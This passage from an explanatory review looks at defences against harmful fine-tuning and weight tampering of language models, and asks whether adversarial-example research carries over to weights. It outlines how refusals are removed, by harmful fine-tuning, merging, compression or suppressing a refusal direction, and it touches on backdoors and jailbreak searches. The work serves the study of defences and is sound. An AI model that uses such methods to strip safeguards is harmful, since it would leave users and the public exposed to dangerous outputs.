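where the sum covers all the examples in the batch and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. A model that still refuses harmful requests will find a refusal more likely than a harmful reply, so r is low and the example has little influence. As a toy example, suppose τ is 1 and a batch has two harmless examples with scores of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −2. The harmful example gets 0.9% of the update instead of a third.

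The method would fail if the model lost its refusals early in training, because the scores would then stop distinguishing harmful examples. Antibody therefore adds safety training beforehand. This training flattens the harmful loss, much as Booster does, and teaches the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B when a fifth of the customer's examples were harmful. The harmful score is the share of replies that a moderation model flagged.

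| Customer's task | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Antibody | Task score, no defence | Task score, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Topics of news stories | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

Antibody was much less effective on a dataset of general instructions. Harmful examples may be harder to distinguish from harmless ones when the harmless ones cover many subjects and formats. Training also ran for 100 passes through that dataset, compared with 20 for the others, so the longer training could be responsible instead.

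Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, constrain the model's attention. An attention head is a part of a layer that decides how much each token draws on the others, and many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, often the first. Liu and colleagues measured this share on harmful answers and on refusals, and called the difference the head's sink divergence, d. During harmful fine-tuning, more heads developed a positive d. Surgery adds a penalty to the training loss:

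λ × average over heads of max(0, d)

A head with a d of 0.1 adds to the penalty, but one with a d of −0.1 does not. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, Surgery reduced the harmful score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 27.6% to 8.9% without lowering its mathematics score. When all the data was harmless, the harmful score fell from 15.1% to 5.5%, so the method may also help with accidental damage. Surgery added three minutes to an 11-minute training run.

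The defence's performance depends heavily on the learning rate. With a rate ten times higher, the harmful score was 23.3% and the model solved 6% of the mathematics problems. With a rate ten times lower, the harmful score was 1.5%, but the model solved 19% of the problems, compared with 48% without the defence. A provider that controls the learning rate can avoid both extremes.

Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for refusals, but refusals may depend on combinations of weights. Suppose a model refuses whenever w₁ + w₂ is above 1. Freezing w₁ doesn't help if training can still lower w₂. The provider could instead freeze the sum, w₁ + w₂, and let training change only the difference, w₁ − w₂.

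In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole matrices. They choose the new coordinates from the model's activations on safety examples, then freeze the coordinates to which refusals are most sensitive. After fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, they measured its vulnerability to direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (lower scores are safer). The average score was 53.8 without protection and 34.0 with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen. Freezing 10% of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7, lower than the 18.4 from freezing half of the ordinary weights.

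The freeze lasts throughout training, so it could also block the curved drift that Springer and colleagues describe. This would work only if the sensitive directions stayed roughly where they started, because the method calculates the coordinates only once.

These results come from the methods' designers, and independent tests of earlier defences were often less favourable. However, defending a model is easier here than when attackers can download its weights. TamperBench also found that tuned defences could help against a short attack that used little harmful data.

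### Repairing and auditing the result

A provider can also repair the model after training. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods including removing the weights most associated with harmful answers, merging the model with its safety-trained original, and projecting an adapter onto directions considered safe. A repair doesn't depend on how the customer trained the model, but it can hide a problem, as happened when models behaved well on standard questions and badly on ones that resembled their training data.

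OpenAI tests finished fine-tuned models for harms such as hate, violence and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and a customer whose model fails is told which category it failed. No category specifically covers deception or insecure code, which fine-tuning can add. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI said it also ran automated safety tests continuously and monitored how customers used their models.

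Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, use an AI agent to check fine-tuned models before the provider deploys them. The agent can examine the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models, and it then assigns a risk score. Unlike a fixed set of tests, it can adapt to an unusual dataset. The researchers tested it on eight kinds of attack and showed that it could detect harmful fine-tuning.

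Even an accurate auditor can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because malicious jobs are probably rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious, and the auditor flags 60% of malicious jobs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 60 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones. A provider could have people review these roughly 1,000 jobs, but it would lose many customers if it rejected them all automatically.

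### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

A provider can avoid these problems by not offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and on July 2 it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers must start their last training jobs before January 6, 2027.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, along with every copy that customers have fine-tuned. It had set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists no other models for fine-tuning, so the service will effectively end eight days after the last training job. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

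OpenAI gave developers a commercial reason for the closure. In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, it told them that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted explanation doesn't mention safety, but the closure removes a way to change OpenAI's models, including for attackers who could have passed its checks.

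Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. AWS and Thinking Machines also offer training on open-weight models. Some former OpenAI customers may now download an open model and train it themselves, with no provider to screen their data or test the result. The overall effect on safety therefore depends on which option OpenAI's former customers choose.

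### Retesting after an update

Companies that use a model need to retest it whenever its weights change, including after routine updates. OpenAI warns in its guide that behaviour differs between versions of its models and tells developers to measure it constantly. Developers will need other tools for this, because OpenAI has scheduled its testing dashboard to close on November 30, 2026, and recommends Promptfoo instead.

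A short test can easily miss a small change. If an updated model now answers a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all n requests in a test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, the chance that a test produces no harmful answers is 37% with 100 requests and 5% with 300. The test should use the exact version that people will run, after any merging or compression, and include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

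### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short value calculated from a model's whole file. It shows whether the file has changed at all, while retesting can show that the model's behaviour has changed. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit value, which in practice changes if even one weight is altered. A company can record the checksum of the version it tested and refuse to load any file whose checksum differs.

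A checksum can detect bit flips only if it is recalculated from the weights in memory. It doesn't help much with compressed copies made by someone else, because the original developer's checksum won't match even if the person who compressed the model was honest. A company can avoid this problem by compressing the original model itself.

A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025. A signature check could have exposed the fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found, if OpenAI signed its real releases and users checked for a signature. Attackers have hidden malicious instructions in templates and scripts, so the signature has to cover those as well as the weights.

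Neither method shows that a model is safe. The Mir2k account could have signed its infected files, and the signatures would have correctly identified Mir2k as the publisher. A developer can also sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

### Rules on model-sharing sites

A model-sharing site can scan uploads for malware, require users to request access, and remove models that break its rules. Removing a model from one site does not remove copies elsewhere, so one of the malicious files Düzgün found was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled it.

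Hugging Face has removed models with weakened refusals only selectively. Such models may have legitimate uses, whereas malware breaks almost any site's rules. A ban that relied on labels would affect only uploaders who describe their models accurately. To enforce a ban more consistently, the site would have to test each model and compare it with the original.

Enforcement could still make such models harder to find. A few accounts produce most of the compressed copies, so removing those accounts would take down a large share of the copies. Other people could re-upload the files, but casual users might not look for them.

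### The EU's threshold for modified models

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting how the model was built. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

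If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models the law classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

Removing refusals takes far less. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so training the 7-billion-weight version took an estimated 8.4 × 10²² operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.8 × 10²². If someone removed the model's refusals by training it five times on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, they would use 250,000 tokens, or about 10¹⁶ operations. Reaching the threshold would take nearly 2.7 million times as much training.

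Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about one six-hundredth of the computation that the one-third rule would require, and editing the weights directly may involve no training.

The rule sensibly spares small companies that adapt a model the paperwork required of a major developer. But it measures a modification's importance by its size. A threshold based on computation will miss almost everyone who publishes an "uncensored" model, because a tiny change can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. A test-based rule could compare the modified model's answers with the original's, but someone would have to run the tests and decide how much change is too much.

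### Protections that survive publication

Once anyone can download the weights, most of a provider's protections become optional.

| Measure | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Continues until someone teaches the model the missing knowledge or supplies it in a prompt |
| Screening, reweighting and auditing fine-tuning jobs | None if users train the model themselves |
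| Filters on requests and replies | None if the user turns them off |
| Withdrawing a faulty version | Stops new downloads from the developer, but not use of existing copies |
| Retesting | Protects companies that choose to do it |
| Checksums and signatures | Identify the original file but don't prevent changes |
| Rules on sharing sites | Make modified copies harder to find on those sites |

Filtering is the only measure in the table that limits what a user who won't cooperate can do with the model, and it covers only the subjects the developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best increase the amount of data and training that harmful fine-tuning requires.

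They also recommend releasing models in stages. A developer can first offer a model through its own service, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards or cancel the weight release if it finds a serious problem. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 this way for 11 days before publishing the weights, although it had already announced the release date. A longer trial without a fixed date would leave more time to find problems. The developer could also use that time to test what malicious fine-tuning can make the model do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

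## Whether the adversarial-example framing carries over

Researchers took the min-max formula from image classifiers to defend language model weights, and most of the resulting defences failed independent tests. Either the method needs more work, or changes to weights are too different a problem. The case for treating the two as one problem has three premises:

1. Both attackers search for a worst-case change close to a point where the model behaves well.
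2. Gradients find that change.
3. Defences and methods of testing depend only on the first two facts.

If all three hold, what researchers learned from images should apply to weights.

The mathematics gives the argument some support. A model's loss L(x; θ) depends on both the input and the weights, and an attacker can change either. In a linear classifier with the score w·x, altering the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, and altering the weights by Δ changes it by Δ·x. In both cases, the effects of a worst-case change add up over many coordinates, while those of a random change mostly cancel. This matches the behavior of language models, which tolerate random weight changes within the safety basin but lose their refusals after brief fine-tuning.

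### Attackers, accidents and gradients

The first premise fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data isn't searching for harmful changes, but the model's refusals can weaken as a side effect. Image research has no close counterpart to this kind of fine-tuning, which is neither random noise nor an attack. Its effects also vary between models. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems seriously damaged one model and barely affected another.

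Even deliberate attackers seldom search for the worst case. PGD directly increases the loss that defines failure. Fine-tuning on harmful examples instead lowers the loss on those examples, which makes the model harmful, but perhaps less harmful than it could be. TamperBench's 40 trials per attack come closer to a worst-case search, but they still give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

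The second premise holds better for weights than for prompts. Weights can change by tiny amounts, like the pixels in the original image attacks, whereas a search for a jailbreak has to swap whole tokens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues report that their gradient-guided prompt searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes through the model, while fine-tuning took between 1 and 16, though their appendix also lists some runs of 50 steps.

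Weakening a model's refusals doesn't require gradients, though. Merging and compression can do it without any training, and someone with the weights can suppress the refusal direction by direct calculation. A defence that only disrupts gradients doesn't stop these methods.

### No natural budget for weights

An image format fixes the scale of a pixel, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows the same pixel change for every classifier. Weights have no such scale, because very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It returns its input unchanged whether both weights are 1 or a is 100 and b is 0.01. Adding 0.01 to b raises the output by 1% in the first version and doubles it in the second. A budget of 0.01 would therefore tightly limit the change in output only for the first version, although the two behave identically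 before the change.

A model's weights can change a lot without changing its answers. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, can move the weights a long way and leave every answer the same. SpecDef uses this freedom when it enlarges some weights and adds layers that cancel the effect.

Two other limits make more sense for weights. One is the ability that the modified model must keep, as in TamperBench, and the other is the data, computation and expertise the attack requires. Casper and colleagues favour the second, since they expect enough fine-tuning to undo any safeguard. But an attacker who alters photographs has to stay within the perturbation budget ε for each one, while an attacker who modifies a model needs these resources only once and can then publish the model for others to use.

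### Small budgets in computer vision

Some researchers already doubted that small perturbation budgets made sense for images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade detection, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle alteration and works every time.

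Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they have to preserve. Some must keep an image recognisable as the same person or scene. Others only need to avoid suspicion, and some can submit anything they like. Malware authors can rewrite as much of a program as they want, provided it still works. Someone who fine-tunes a model is in much the same position, because the model has to keep working but its weights can change by any amount.

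A defence built for one budget may give no protection outside it. When Gilmer and colleagues wrote, nobody had broken Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network within its ℓ∞ budget. But when Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by any amount, the network misclassified every digit. Drawing random lines across a digit also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. Weight defences have a similar weakness. PATCHER gave much less protection when the attack data came from an unfamiliar collection.

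In the simplest attack on an image classifier, the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for an error. Adversarial training made this attack easier on CIFAR-10 because it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The equivalent for language models is to download one and use it without modifying it, which was enough for the hacking tests on Kimi K3.

Small perturbation budgets had the practical advantage that a program could score the classifier's answers without asking a person. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 they mostly hadn't. Goodfellow, who helped write both papers, still thought that work on small perturbations could be useful basic research.

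Goodfellow has also defined an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a budget, so the lack of a natural one is a weaker objection to the framing than it first appears. The definition does still require an input and an error.

### Errors and changed dispositions

Image researchers limit the perturbation size ε so that the true label stays the same, and no one would dispute that an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Changing a model's weights leaves the prompt unchanged, but people can disagree about the right answer to it. For example, a developer may want its model to refuse questions about software exploits, while a security company fine-tunes the model to answer them. The developer would then count as a failure the same reply that the company wanted.

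Scoring the answers is harder too. Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other tests of harmfulness on tampered models. Increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated with increases on the other tests at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54. The tests generally all show that a model has become more harmful, but their results are less consistent on how much.

A lost refusal is also a different kind of failure from a wrong label. A fooled classifier mistakes a cat for a dog. Fine-tuning changed the disposition of Cao and colleagues' models to refuse harmful requests, but it did not make them confuse those requests with harmless ones. Emergent misalignment is an even clearer change of disposition, since it affects answers to harmless questions.

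The distinction matters for safety because greater ability usually reduces errors but makes a model without refusals more dangerous. Accidental damage falls between the two cases because it changes the model's disposition, but the company sees the change as a defect and will want to repair it.

### One input or every input

In the original image attack, each alteration affects one photograph, whereas a change to the weights can affect every prompt. For example, a linear model with the score w·x might represent two harmful requests as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the weights raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.6, even if the attacker aimed only at the first. It also raises the score of a harmless request represented as (0.5, 0) by 0.5, and unintended changes like this can damage the model's ordinary abilities.

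Changing a model's weights doesn't always have a broader effect than attacking its inputs. A universal perturbation can fool a classifier on most photographs, and some jailbreaks work with many different requests. A weight edit made with ROME can change one fact while leaving most others unchanged, and a backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger. The more important difference is that the attacker has to supply a universal perturbation each time, whereas altered weights affect people who never agreed to the change and may not know about it.

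### What a certificate would prove

Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem applies to any list of numbers, so in principle it could certify a model against changes to its weights. For one prompt, the defender would add random noise to the weights many times and take the most common verdict, either "refuse" or "answer". If each weight gets noise of standard deviation σ, and 99% of the noisy copies refuse, no weight change with an ℓ2 norm below

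R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33σ

can alter the verdict. With n weights, however, the noise itself has a typical norm of σ√n. For 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so the certified radius is only 0.0026% of the noise that the model has to tolerate. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, the figure is 0.6%.

If the model still works with noise equal to a tenth of its weights' total norm, the certificate would cover changes of up to 0.00026% of that norm. Changing every weight by 0.01% would exceed this limit by a factor of 38.

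The main problem, which a larger radius would not solve, is that the certificate applies to the whole procedure of adding noise and counting votes. The defender runs that procedure for an image classifier, but an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can leave it out. Gilmer and colleagues ask of any attack who moves first and whether the two sides play again. The developer of an open-weight model moves once, and every attacker can then study the released file for as long as they like. A fine-tuning service is closer to the image setting, because the provider can respond to new attacks and still runs the finished model.

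Bit-flip attacks are the weight-level threat that best fits the adversarial-example framing. Rowhammer can flip only certain bits, so the attack has a natural budget. The owner still wants the same answers, the defender still runs the program, and a few chosen flips do far more damage than random ones. If anyone could prove that no 25 flips would disable a model's refusals, that proof would therefore be a meaningful guarantee.

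### Tampering tests as a forecast of jailbreaks

The two kinds of attack might still exploit the same weaknesses. There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection in one direction. If an attacker alters the input to a layer by δ, the layer's output changes by Wδ. A change to the weights can have the same effect on that input:

Δ = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖², which gives Δx = Wδ

A layer that doubles its input turns 5 into 10. Raising the input to 5.5 gives 11, and so does raising the weight from 2 to 2.2. A model that withstands every weight change of a certain size should therefore withstand the corresponding input changes. The reverse doesn't follow, because the new weight also affects other inputs. An input of 10 now gives 22 instead of 20, which no change to the first input can do. Real prompts contain many tokens and pass through many layers, so this example is only a reason to look for a link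 between the two kinds of robustness.

To look for one, Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose hazardous biology knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model during each run. Adding a public TAR model gave them 65 models. They tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each, and used WMDP's biology questions to measure how much knowledge came back. Two kinds of tampering altered internal states, one deleted the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text.

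The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. So in practice, fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what an unseen prompt attack could achieve.

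Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Success rates for altering internal states, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all rose with those for prompt attacks. But prompt attacks' success rates correlated much more strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97) than with those of tampering attacks. When the researchers used three attacks to predict the strongest prompt attack's success on a model, allowing tampering attacks among the three raised R², the share of variation explained, from 0.77 to 0.82. Tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

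The cautious estimate can be far too high. These are the WMDP biology scores for the best version from four of the methods, where guessing would score 25%:

| Method for removing knowledge | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, which trains a model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
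| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts added only one or two points to the last three models, but tampering added 40 points to one and 8 to another. An evaluator who saw only the tampering results would have ranked circuit breaking far below TAR, although the two resisted prompts almost equally well. The TAR model's writing was also so poor that its resistance may be of little use.

Some of the correlation probably comes from the experiment's design. A version saved early in training has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while a later version has more to regain. The success of unrelated attacks would therefore still be correlated. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models that had lost their hazardous knowledge and kept their other abilities, but the 65 models still came from only a few training runs on one base model.

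They also found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which they took as a sign of shared mechanisms. But five of the 11 attacks were closely correlated prompt attacks, so it is less surprising that a few patterns explained most of the variation. The strongest pattern separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which counts against treating fine-tuning and prompting as one kind of attack.

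The evidence is weakest for refusals. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, too few to settle the matter. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on those eight, but the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of prompt attacks. Tampering success did correlate with the success of a commercial attack that works over several messages, but tampering did not reliably beat that attack.

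In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues that a developer could base a closed model's safety case, the argument that it is safe to deploy, on its resistance to brief fine-tuning. Passing such a test would be reassuring, but failing it would be much weaker evidence that the model is unsafe, since circuit breaking held up well against prompts despite failing badly under tampering. By Casper's account, the best defences in mid-2025 withstood only dozens of training examples, so this argument would have worked for few models.

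### Perturbed weights, PATCHER and jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts written for Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B often stopped working after small random changes to the models' weights. The Llama test had only six prompts, so each one accounts for nearly 17 percentage points of the success rate. Four of the six worked on the original model.

One plausible explanation is that an automated search stops as soon as a prompt succeeds, so the prompt may succeed only narrowly. If a jailbreak gives "Sure" a score of 2.1 and "Sorry" a score of 2.0, a random shift of 0.2 towards "Sorry" restores the refusal. If a plain harmful request gives "Sorry" a lead of 3, the model still refuses after a shift of 0.2 in either direction.

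Peng and colleagues mention random weight changes as a simple defence, but note that an attacker could design prompts to work against several altered copies at once. Athalye and colleagues defeated randomised defences against adversarial images in much the same way. The finding makes jailbreaks look more like adversarial examples, because both can depend on the exact weights. It provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because the weight changes here helped the defender.

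PATCHER is better evidence for a link. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also compares PATCHER with latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations during training. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | Gradient-guided prompt | Examples in the prompt | Prompt rewritten by another model |
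|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | not reported | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

In this model, resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to prompt attacks seem to go together broadly, but not exactly. Vaccine and TAR did much worse than ordinary training after fine-tuning and also did worse against every prompt attack, while PATCHER did better on both. Booster is an exception, since it did slightly worse than ordinary training after fine-tuning but better against all three prompt attacks. TAR's results also show that training against weight changes doesn't always help against prompt attacks.

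A simpler possible explanation for this pattern is that some methods just taught the models, which all started without safety training, to refuse more reliably. Researchers could test this by comparing PATCHER with ordinary training continued until both models refuse equally well before any attack. Latent adversarial training came close to PATCHER on two of the three prompt attacks, so perturbing the weights may not be necessary.

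### Four other ways to frame the problem

Other fields offer different comparisons, each with its own predictions and advice.

| Framing | Prediction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting in continual learning | Any further training can weaken refusals unless it also rehearses them | Mix in safety examples, protect the weights that matter and retest |
| Elicitation of retained knowledge | Brief training brings back suppressed abilities, while new ones take far more | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and test what fine-tuning brings out |
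| Software integrity | A safeguard inside a file won't survive an owner who is determined to remove it | Verify files and run important safeguards on computers the defender controls |
| Control of proliferation | Harm depends on who has capable copies, and recalling them is impossible | Decide before release, release in stages and track what spreads |

Continual learning is the study of training a model on one task after another. Networks often get worse at an old task while learning a new one, because the same weights serve both. This interference explains accidental damage, which the adversarial framing does not, and it correctly predicts that adding safety examples helps. It doesn't by itself explain why refusals can fade much faster than other abilities, as they did in Guo and colleagues' Qwen model. The remedies from continual learning also work only if the trainer wants to keep the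 refusals.

The elicitation framing best explains the difference between weak and strong safeguards. In Che and colleagues' experiments, one training step on text with no hazardous content raised biology scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight removal methods. That text couldn't have taught the missing knowledge, so the models must have retained it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned the subject, resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text. The adversarial framing gives no reason to expect this difference, since both kinds of model do badly on the test before an attack. The elicitation framing is less helpful for backdoors and planted facts, where the attacker adds something new.

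Similarly, a skilled owner of a program can unlock a feature that the maker has locked, but has to write one that the maker left out of a trial version. The comparison with software works well for suppliers, insiders and thieves, but badly for accidents. Editing one part of an ordinary program rarely disables an unrelated check, whereas training a model on mathematics problems can weaken its refusal of requests about crime.

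The proliferation framing is about what happens after someone has modified a model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most people who use these tools don't need to know how to fine-tune a model, because someone else has done it. This framing is useful to a developer deciding whether to release weights and to a government deciding what to regulate, but not to a company whose hosted model has got worse after an update.

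### A verdict on each component

The third premise is the weakest. Image defences also rely on a fixed attack budget, an agreed correct answer and a defender who runs the final model, and attacks on downloaded weights usually lack all three. The methods for testing defences depend much less on these conditions. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 image defences that three papers had already shown to be weaker than reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar gap for language models, where designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the defences withstand several hundred at best.

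| Component of the framing | Does it carry over to weights? |
|---|---|
| Search for a worst-case change | Yes for deliberate attacks, no for accidental damage |
| Gradients as the means of attack | Mostly, though direct edits, merging and compression need no training |
| Small perturbation budget | No; the attacker's cost and the ability retained are better limits |
| Unchanged correct answer | Only if everyone accepts the developer's standard |
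| Failure as an error | Rarely; a lost refusal is usually a changed disposition |
| One altered input | No; most weight changes affect many prompts |
| Adversarial training | Partly; it can help against short attacks on a hosted service |
| Testing with adaptive attacks | Yes, and it matters more because attackers have more options |
| Certificates | Not for downloaded weights, but possibly for bit flips |
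| A shared weakness to prompts and tampering | Plausible for removed knowledge, unproven for refusals |
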